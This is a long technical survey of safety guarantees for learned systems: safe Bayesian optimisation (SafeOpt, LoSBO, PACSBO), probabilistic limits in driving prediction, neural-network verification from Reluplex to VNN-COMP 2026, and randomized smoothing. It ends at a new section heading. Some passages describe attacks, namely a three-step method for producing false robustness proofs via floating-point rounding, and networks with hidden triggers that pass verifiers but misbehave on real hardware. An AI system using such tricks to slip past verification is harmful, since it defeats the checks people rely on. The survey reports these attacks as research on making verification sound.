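Suppose the threshold is 0, the score changes by at most 2 per unit of gain, and the lower end of the interval at a gain of 1.0 is 0.6. Every gain from 0.7 to 1.3 is then safe. A trial at 1.3 may raise the lower end there and extend the set. The program cannot jump across a wide band of unsafe settings, so it looks for the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best overall.

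Safety depends on the second step. If the true scores always lie inside their intervals, every trial is safe. If β is too small, the lower end of an interval can be above the true score, and the program may then admit an unsafe setting.

### The theorem and the number B

An engineer who tunes a controller by hand can calculate a stability margin from a model of the machine. SafeOpt is appealing largely because it needs no such model, but it does need an assumption about how rough f is. The measure of roughness is the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions built from the Gaussian process's kernel. The kernel is a formula for how closely the scores at two settings are related. A common one is exp(−d²/(2s²)), where d is the distance between the settings and s is a length scale that the engineer chooses.

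With this kernel, a single smooth hump of height 1 has norm 1. A function that takes the values +1 and −1 at two distant settings can have a norm as low as 1.4. If the two settings are a fifth of a length scale apart, the norm must be at least 10.

The theorem assumes that the norm of f is at most a known number B, that L is correct, that the noise averages zero and never exceeds a known size, and that the starting settings are safe. If the program computes β from B by a stated formula, then with probability at least 1 − δ every trial in the run is safe. With the same probability, the program comes within any chosen distance of the best reachable score after a finite number of trials. The probability is over the measurement noise. The function is fixed, and the guarantee holds for every function with a norm up to B.

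The formula for trial t is

β² = 2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ),

where γ is the most information that t measurements can give about f. (Sui and colleagues use the symbols β and B for what appears here as β² and B².)

The large constant makes the formula almost unusable. With B = 10, δ = 0.01, noise of about 0.1 and the kernel above, the interval after one trial extends about 45 in each direction, even at the setting just tried. A function with norm 10 can't exceed 10 anywhere, so an interval that wide adds no information, and the safe set would hardly grow.

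### A constant in place of the computed factor

Experimenters chose β themselves instead. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a heuristic for β. They list papers that set β to 2, 3 or 4, and infer from the description of the original 2015 experiments that those used a heuristic too. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter version for control engineers, gives 2 as the usual choice and says that all theoretical safety guarantees are lost as a result.

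The number 2 probably seemed a natural choice because a normally distributed quantity falls within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. But that 95% applies to one setting at one step, and it treats f as a random draw from the Gaussian process. SafeOpt needs intervals that hold at all settings and all steps simultaneously, for a single fixed f.

A doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori already contained a better formula for β, though few people in machine learning used it. The formula sets β equal to B plus a noise term and is easy to compute. In the example above, it gives an interval of about ±1.4, compared with ±0.2 for β = 2. Because the noise term is positive, β = 2 can agree with this formula only when the norm of f is below 2.

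Fiedler and colleagues tested the constant on 100 randomly generated functions with a known norm of 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the whole function lay inside the band given by β = 2. On average, part of the function fell outside the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882, so the result depended heavily on the function. This 27% is a poor guide to how often SafeOpt itself would fail, because the measurements covered only a quarter of the range that the researchers checked, whereas SafeOpt takes its measurements near the settings it is considering.

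Fiedler and colleagues got more direct evidence by running SafeOpt. They again used 100 functions with norm 10, and ran each version of the program 10,000 times on each function. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value so that part of the range was unsafe. In the versions that computed β, they set δ to 0.01.

| How the program set β | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
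|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula, with the norm understated as 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, with the true norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Formula, with the norm overstated as 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

When the norm was understated, the average rate of unsafe runs was 0.859%, below the 1% that δ allows. The guarantee still failed, because the theorem covers each function separately and the rate for the worst function was 13 times the limit. An engineer tuning one machine has only one function and can't tell whether it is typical.

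Fiedler and colleagues introduce the problem with a single function on which β = 2 led to unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. That rate matches the worst of the hundred functions, so 3.95% better represents the group. Neither number is an estimate for real machines, since nobody knows the norms of their score functions.

### The case for the heuristic

SafeOpt with a constant β has worked on real hardware. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause applied it to the controller of a four-rotor drone, starting from controller parameters that were already safe. They are among those who used β = 2, and their variant, which became popular in robotics, also leaves out the Lipschitz constant. Other researchers have used SafeOpt or its relatives for deep brain stimulation, robot learning and tuning a particle accelerator. Fiedler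 and colleagues accept that these reported successes show the heuristic can be useful in practice.

That may be enough for many laboratories. If a crash only means repeating a run, a few crashes are acceptable in exchange for faster learning, and the last two rows of the table show how much can be lost through caution. Some robot experiments also included a backup controller, a form of run-time assurance, so their safety did not depend on β alone.

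However, SafeOpt was meant for problems where even the first failure is unacceptable, such as tuning a spinal implant without causing the patient pain. An experimenter who raises β after an early accident has found a reasonable value, but too late to prevent that accident. The record is also still short for such problems, since by the rule of three, 30 tuning sessions without an unsafe trial would only put an upper bound of about 10% on the chance of one per session.

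The safety of SafeOpt as people ran it was therefore an empirical claim. As far as Fiedler and colleagues could find, nobody had run the program that the theorem described. Researchers made the substitution openly. Fiedler and colleagues could list the constants paper by paper, and *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) also notes that numerous applications use a constant multiple. Still, nobody measured the consequences for nine years.

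### Replacing the norm with a limit on slope

The better formula for β restores the theorem only if the engineer can supply B. It is harmless to assume that f belongs to the family, and so has a finite norm, because every possible f does when the list of settings is finite and the kernel is one of the most common ones. Supplying a B that is certainly above that norm is much harder. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that an engineer could use to get an upper limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. Several yield only lower limits when computed from data. Choosing a very large B doesn't work either, because the program then gets stuck at its starting point.

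Their solution, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the norm from the safety argument. Suppose a trial at x returns y, and the noise is never larger than E. The true score at x is then at least y − E, and the score at a setting a distance d away is at least y − E − L × d. If that number is at least h, the setting is safe. This is the entire proof. It uses no probability, so LoSBO has a worst-case guarantee, which is stronger than the original theorem's. The Gaussian process still helps to choose among the safe settings, but an error in it can no longer make a trial unsafe, so the engineer can set β to any value.

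In the same comparison as the table above, LoSBO had no unsafe trials, failed to get started in only 0.018% of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.90%, better than every version of SafeOpt. But it loses the proof that the program eventually finds the best reachable setting.

LoSBO assumes that L and E are known, but the 2015 theorem already assumed both, so in theory the repair removes one assumption and adds none. In practice, engineers often don't know L. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Engineers can't simply measure it either, because the measurements would have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues reply that a slope has a clear physical meaning and that engineers can derive a limit from physics or detailed simulations. In their own tests, they calculated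 L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine.

The difficulty is greatest near the edge of stability. Tokmak and colleagues describe a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at each step. With a = 0.9999 the state shrinks towards zero, and with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. They use this example to explain why norms tend to be large in unsafe regions, but it applies equally to slopes. A bound that allows for such an edge may be so large that the safe set hardly grows, and a smaller bound may be false near the edge, where it matters. The Rohrs counterexample had an edge of this kind, at a gain the designer did not know.

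### Estimating the norm from data

Another approach keeps the norm and tries to learn it during the run. The norm of the fitted curve approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate, so using it as the estimate errs on the unsafe side. To correct for this in PACSBO, Tokmak and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the true norm from the norm of the fitted curve and the density of the measurements. The program then generates many random functions that pass close to the data and checks that the prediction exceeds their average norm by a statistical margin. If the check keeps failing, the program multiplies the prediction by a safety factor chosen by the user.

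Tokmak and colleagues prove that the estimate is above the true norm with high probability, provided that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of f. They acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate this condition, especially ones with a very large norm when there are few measurements. They did not prove that the whole program is safe, and left that to later work. On a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm balances upright, PACSBO made 15 measurements without a failure.

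The 2025 paper by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues supplies the missing proof by assuming instead that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same probability distribution. If so, a value that exceeds most of the random norms probably exceeds the norm of f. With the numbers used in the paper's experiments, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that a run is free of unsafe trials with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. The guarantee would therefore still hold if roughly one run in nine included an unsafe trial.

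The experimental results were much better than this. The program underestimated the norm for only 2 of 200 test functions, and it tuned a real pendulum in 30 trials, none of them unsafe. But the test functions were randomly constructed in much the same way as the functions the program generates for comparison, so those 200 results are weak evidence of how the program would perform on a machine whose score function looks different.

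Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that f comes from, and that they have in effect placed a prior on it. The SafeOpt theorem covers every function with a norm up to B and treats only the noise as random. The new theorem also treats the function as random, so it covers most functions from a distribution that the programmer chose.

### Changing what the guarantee promises

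Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, avoid assumptions about the shape of the function by guaranteeing that the share of unsafe trials stays at or below a rate α that the user chooses. They use conformal prediction, a family of methods for calibrating a model's uncertainty against observed results. In the online version, the program adjusts its intervals after each trial according to how reliable its earlier decisions were. If the safety measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability and requires a known limit on how often large errors occur.

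The rate α can be small but not zero. With α = 0.1, a run of 50 trials may include five unsafe ones. That may be acceptable in one of the paper's motivating examples, a company screening drug candidates for side effects, but it makes little sense for a drone that the first unsafe trial would destroy. Both guarantees use the word "safety", but SafeOpt's means that no trial is unsafe, while this one allows a limited number of unsafe trials.

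*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) presents Pick-to-Learn, a general framework that certifies a finished design rather than the trials that lead to it. It can be wrapped around any method that produces a controller from data. Pick-to-Learn starts with an initial design and an empty training list. It checks the design against all the data not on the list, adds the case the design handles worst, and redesigns the controller from the enlarged list. It stops when the current design satisfies the requirement on every remaining case.

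If the list is still short at that point, most of the data have in effect served as a test that the design passed. The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that the design fails on a new case, based on the length of the list and the total amount of data. Unlike the usual method of setting aside a test set, this leaves all the data available for the design. The theorem does not depend on how the design method works.

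Paccagnan and colleagues rightly call the method "distribution-free", since the engineer doesn't need to know the distribution. But the method still assumes that the data are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the controller will meet later. The amount of data also limits how tight the bounds can be. With 500 cases and a confidence of 99.9999%, the theorem can't guarantee a failure probability below about 3.3%, even if the initial design handles every case.

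### How small the failure probability must be on a road

A safety guarantee may be too weak even when all its assumptions hold. SafeOpt's δ covers an entire tuning session, which an engineer might run once, but a driverless car relies on its guarantee each time it plans a path around other road users. If the guarantee allows a failure probability of 0.001 per encounter, the expected number of failures over 10,000 encounters could be as high as ten. If the encounters are independent and the true probability equals the bound, the chance of no failures is about 1 in 22,000.

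*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) surveys methods that predict where people and their cars will go. They typically surround the predicted path with a tube that should contain the real path with probability 1 − δ, and the planner keeps the robot out of the tube. Almost all the papers surveyed used a δ of 0.001 or more, but Cheng and colleagues argue that safety-critical uses need a δ below 10^-8. The table converts some of their figures into driving time per expected violation, for a planning period of ten seconds.

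| δ per ten seconds | Where the figure comes from | Driving time per violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Lowest value found for quantile regression, which learns the width of the tube directly from data | 3 minutes |
| 0.01 | Lowest value found for scenario optimisation, which builds the tube from situations already observed | 17 minutes |
| 0.001 | Lowest value found for Gaussian models | 2.8 hours |
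| 10^-7 | Upper limit for human drivers, from US road-safety data | 3.2 years |
| 10^-8 | Level that Cheng and colleagues call for | 32 years |

The comparison with human drivers is rough, because a car that leaves its predicted tube doesn't necessarily hit anything. The other driver may brake, or the lane may be empty. But 0.001 is 10,000 times larger than 10^-7, so nearly all of these departures would have to be harmless to account for the difference.

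Researchers can't close the gap just by entering a smaller δ in the same formulas. Cheng and colleagues tested this on highD, a data set of vehicle paths filmed by drones on German motorways. They made the task as easy as they could. Every test situation had close matches in the training data, the model was given each driver's intended lane, and each prediction had to hold for only two seconds before the next one replaced it. Gaussian models were reasonably accurate for a δ of 0.01 or more. Below that they became badly wrong, and the tested models often misjudged the probability of rare events by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better at low δ, because the way people deviate from their usual paths isn't Gaussian.

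Wider tubes also make driving impractical. A tube of five standard deviations (a δ of roughly 10^-7 if the Gaussian model is right) extended into the neighbouring lanes, so another car could hardly drive alongside. Drivers do occasionally swerve that far, but a car whose planner always allows for it can barely move.

Methods that assume no shape for the distribution avoid the Gaussian error but need far more data. Certifying a failure probability of 10^-8 with 99% confidence under the Pick-to-Learn theorem would require about 650 million independent cases, even if the initial design handled all of them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not solve the problem, and suggest combining learned patterns of behaviour with prior knowledge of the rules people follow when they interact on the road.

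## Formal verification of neural networks and what "verified" and "certified" cover

Formal verification relies on proof rather than large amounts of data. A trained neural network is a fixed formula, so a program called a verifier can try to prove a statement about its output for every input in some region. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as safe is safe, and complete if it can prove or disprove every such statement given enough time. A sound verifier gives a worst-case guarantee for a learned component, but only for the property that someone wrote down and the network as the verifier represents it.

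### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses sensor readings about a nearby aircraft to choose one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table, computed by balancing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that a prototype set of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

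A separate network handles each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five measurements: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It scores each advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

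A table has a finite number of entries, and an engineer can look up any of them. A network also produces advisories between those entries, where nobody has specified an answer. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that such testing could not rule out faulty advisories between the tested points, and built a verifier, Reluplex, to look for them.

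### How Reluplex proves a property

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Engineers call this function a ReLU and describe the unit as active or inactive. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can determine whether any input in the region breaks the property. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many for a program to check one by one.

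A network with one input x and two hidden units shows how to avoid most of this work. The first unit computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output y is their sum. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y stays below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their separate maximums gives only y ≤ 2, which is too weak. The engineer can instead split the problem by whether the first unit is active. If it is active, x is at least 0, so the second unit is inactive and y = x, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and y = −x, which is again at most 1. Because this split also settles the second unit, no further split is needed to prove the property for every x in the range.

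Reluplex searches for a violation of the desired property by looking for values that satisfy the limits on the inputs, the network's equations and the opposite of the property. It treats the numbers entering and leaving each ReLU as separate variables, allows them to be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. It also narrows the range of each variable, which often determines whether other units are active or inactive without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

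No input in the region violates the property if every case ends in a contradiction, but a consistent set of values in any case is a counterexample. Katz and colleagues proved that this procedure is sound and complete. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so some networks will probably always take impractically long to verify. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

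### How much the ten properties cover

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The times in the table are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex finished.

| Situation | Required result | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 |
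| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the best option | Proved for 42 networks | 8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | "Clear of conflict" is not the best option | Proved for 42 networks | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network | 50 |
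| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Unfinished for 1 network | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | False for 1 network | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left turn | Proved for 1 network | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, a different network from 6 | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network | 6 |

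In about ten days of computing, Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network and found counterexamples for 36. The counterexample to property 8, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, confirmed a fault that engineers had already seen in simulations and planned to fix by retraining. The developers decided that the behaviour that violated property 2 was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The property had therefore been a poor description of what they wanted.

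Each property covers a box of inputs, and most of the boxes are small. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both near top speed. By volume, this box is about one part in 40 million of the full input range. Volume is a crude measure, since the box contains some of the most dangerous encounters. But the required result is also weak, because a network that advised any turn would pass. Only property 7 covered the full range of a network's inputs, and Reluplex timed out on it.

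Katz and colleagues' proofs cover only the networks' scores in selected boxes of inputs. None of the ten properties guarantees that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move and on a whole sequence of advisories. Jeannin and colleagues had studied a related controller, while it was still a lookup table, to find regions in which collisions cannot occur. Katz and colleagues suggested combining that analysis with theirs but did not do so in the 2017 paper.

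Specifications are even harder to write for images, since nobody has a formula for which pixel patterns show a pedestrian. Researchers therefore usually verify local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every input within a chosen distance of one example. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for this at five input points. At the first point, the advisory could change within a distance of 0.05 but not within 0.025. A locally robust network can still give the wrong answer for every input within the chosen distance, and the guarantee doesn't cover examples that nobody checked.

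### Rounding errors and false proofs

Reluplex's soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2^24 is 2^24 + 2, so 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. Calculated from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 therefore equals 0, while 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 equals 1. Rounding errors like this occur in both the verifier and the running network.

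Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of steps. The program measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10^-6. They wrote that this increased their confidence but "does not guarantee soundness". *DeepSafe*, which used Reluplex later in 2017, describes it as "a sound and complete simplex-based verification procedure". That description is true of the mathematical procedure but omits the warning about the program.

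Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that someone could deliberately find false proofs. They trained one small network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise photographs of ten kinds of object, then checked their local robustness with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial optimisation program. They ran the networks with five methods from the software library PyTorch that compute the same layers and are mathematically equivalent but round differently.

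Their attack had three steps.

1. Take an image that the verifier declares robust and dim it until the verifier only just declares it robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change to the image that brings the network closest to a different answer.
3. Make tiny random changes, of at most two ten-millionths of the brightness range, until rounding tips the running network into a different answer.

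Jia and Rinard tried five methods on 32 images from each of two data sets and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Each success is an image that the running network classifies differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. Winograd convolution, the fastest and least accurate method, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

The 82 successes don't show how often false proofs occur for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard had moved each image to the edge of the verifier's decision. They argue that leaving a margin, for example by verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, doesn't solve the problem because a network can magnify rounding errors by any amount. They also tested CROWN, a verifier that overestimates the network's range and may return no answer. CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original digit images but returned no answer for all the dimmed ones, so the attack failed.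 Jia and Rinard then designed a network to exploit rounding, and CROWN wrongly verified it as robust.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Some verifiers already allowed for rounding in their own calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that this solves only part of the problem. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic. They call it practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce. The two properties differ because hardware and software may add the same numbers in different orders, sometimes from one run to the next.

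To demonstrate this, they built networks with hidden triggers. In the hardest version, one unit adds 512 ones, then adds 2^24 and subtracts it (or 2^53 in the 64-bit format). Adding from left to right gives 512. If the large number comes first, rounding removes each 1 added after it, and the result is 0. The rest of the network behaves normally when the unit gives 512 and changes its answers when the unit gives 0. A verifier that adds from left to right never includes 0 among the possible results, even if it carefully tracks its own rounding. Another trigger detects whether the computer is using 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

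Szász and colleagues added these triggers to a digit classifier and ran it in eight environments that combined two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes (the number of images processed at once). Accuracy was 98.11% in normal operation and 0.11% when a trigger fired. For one network, changing the batch size from 10 to 1 on the same graphics processor alone caused the drop. They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images.

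| What the trigger detects | Where the network misbehaved | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | In the targeted format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | None of the 8 | 10 of 10 |

None of the verifiers was practically sound. The third row is the strongest evidence, because six configurations approved a network that then failed on real hardware. The failure in the last row was possible in principle but did not occur in any environment tested. A user could avoid the problem in the first row by verifying and running the network in the same number format.

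An attacker chose the weights in all these networks. This matters to a company that buys a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a verifier to approve it. The risk is different for engineers who train their own network, but they can't prove that it is safe from rounding errors without a bound on those errors.

### Repairs since 2020

Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic, a common technique, can be made sound, though they did not offer a practically sound verifier. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper limit through each calculation, and these limits are correct if it follows the exact order of operations that the deployed network uses. The engineer must know that order and keep it fixed. Some software libraries always calculate in the same order, but *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check network computations within set tolerances, notes that they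 are significantly slower and take considerable engineering effort. Jia and Rinard suggested instead restricting the network to a coarse set of numbers so that rounding errors can't accumulate.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with. Much like SafeOpt, the certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the top class's score exceeds every other score by more than the constant times the largest permitted change in the input, no permitted change can alter the answer. Tobler and colleagues had written and formally verified a certifier of this kind that calculates in exact fractions. Only the network still used floating-point arithmetic.

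Murray still found false certificates, but for ordinary networks they involved changes of about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6. At the sizes the researchers cared about, 0.141 to 0.3, an automated search of certified test images found no failures. Murray then added a very large constant to the last hidden layer of each network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in floating point it magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. The digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. For the network trained on photographs, the search refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

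Murray's solution is to require the top class to lead by the original amount plus a bound on how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the permitted region. The new certifier rejected every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample, and on most of the networks it rejected few valid ones. The method currently covers networks of simple fully connected layers. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, has checked the theory, except for some standard facts about matrices that Murray takes as axioms. The certifier that produced the results is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified, so a smaller gap between proof and program remains.

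### Randomized smoothing and the word "certified"

Methods that analyse a network unit by unit become slower as networks grow. As of 2019, exact methods had not handled networks larger than about 100,000 units. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the first tight guarantee for randomized smoothing, which works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs.

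The method builds a smoothed classifier g from an ordinary classifier f. Noisy copies of an image x are made by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and g returns the class that f would choose most often over all possible noisy copies. Suppose f chooses "cat" for a fraction p of the copies, where p is more than one half. An attacker then changes the image by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The goal is to find how large r can be before g might stop returning "cat".

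Since nothing is known about f except p, the proof considers the worst possible f. The noise is the same in every direction, so only position along the direction of the attack matters. The worst f returns "cat" for every noisy copy up to some threshold in that direction and another class for every copy beyond it, because this arrangement loses "cat" votes fastest as the image moves. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For f to return "cat" with probability p, the threshold must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the attack it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r away, and the fraction of "cat" votes has fallen to

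Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is greater than one half as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could change a single pixel by 0.58, or 100 pixels by about 0.06 each, without changing the answer. The theorem is a worst-case guarantee that covers every change smaller than the radius and makes no assumption about f. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

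Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it. In most of the experiments, the program classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculated a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% probability. "Certified" therefore means that the program had at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius within which g can change its answer.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If the classifier assigns all n copies the same class, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For the values above, this bound is 0.99993, so no certified radius can exceed about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer. This is the rule of three with 6.9 in place of 3, because the confidence is higher. A radius of 5σ would need about 24 million copies. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one full-size photograph, and at that speed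 24 million copies would take more than seven hours.

This weakening is mild. The randomness comes from noise that the program generates, much as a Bloom filter's randomness comes from its hash functions, so the bound doesn't depend on what future images look like. Increasing the confidence by reducing α to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. But α applies to each image separately, so 10,000 certificates at α = 0.001 could include ten false ones on average.

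The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, which nobody can run exactly. In practice, a program classifies each image by taking a vote over a sample of noisy copies, and abstains if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could stay within the certified radius and still make the vote close enough to force frequent abstentions.

They were open about the sampling, calling their results "approximate certified accuracy" and contrasting them with the deterministic guarantees of a competing method. The paper's abstract is less careful. It reports "a certified top-1 accuracy of 49%" for changes smaller than 0.5, without mentioning α or that the figure comes from 500 images. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines a smoothing guarantee in general terms, using exact probabilities. This describes the theorem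 accurately, but a reader who sees only that definition won't learn that certificates for neural networks depend on estimates.

### Neural network verification in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which researchers compare verifiers. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The test problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, now with a time limit of 116 seconds per property. Reluplex took more than two days on one of these properties.

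The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But parameter counts make verification seem more scalable than it is. The competition had only 18 problems for VGG16, and some allowed a change to just one pixel. Another network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters, and the researchers who supplied them had to remove layers and simplify the design. Murray notes that Lipschitz-based certification has recently reached models with billions of parameters. These guarantees still cover only small changes to individual inputs, much less than proposals for proving advanced AI safe would require.

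Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. Kaulen supplied several image classifiers trained to make proofs possible. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the best of them on photographs of ten kinds of object classified 83.5% of test images correctly and had a proof of robustness for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, the best figures were 57.7% and 35.5%, from two different networks. Even on networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

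The competition awards the same points for proofs and weaker guarantees, and its score table doesn't separate them. A tool gets ten points for correctly reporting that a property holds and loses 150 for reporting it wrongly. Most tools report that a property holds only after completing a proof. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can also use a method that provides only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, tests many inputs and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation within the range of outputs it has seen. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Both teams disclosed their methods.

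In 2026, the organisers also tightened the rules on rounding. Earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The new rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with one fixed version of a standard program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary may still give different results on other software.

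Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none and finished second. A clean record is empirical evidence of soundness, but the competition can detect only some errors. The organisers don't know the right answer to most problems in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

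A counterexample can easily be checked by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check unless the verifier also produces a proof that a separate program can check. Katz and colleagues proposed such proofs in 2017 as one way to deal with rounding errors. Several research groups have since developed methods for producing them, and Ladner and colleagues describe making the proofs compulsory as a longer-term goal.

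## Car safety standards and the move from faults to performance limits

The difficulty of writing specifications for images causes even more trouble in the car industry, whose main safety standard assumes that engineers can specify in writing what each component must do. That standard is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. It deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a camera system can fail to detect a pedestrian even when every part works as built. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the function as designed or trained is not good enough. ISO covered such hazards in two later documents, ISO 21448 (2022) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024).

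### What ISO 26262 requires

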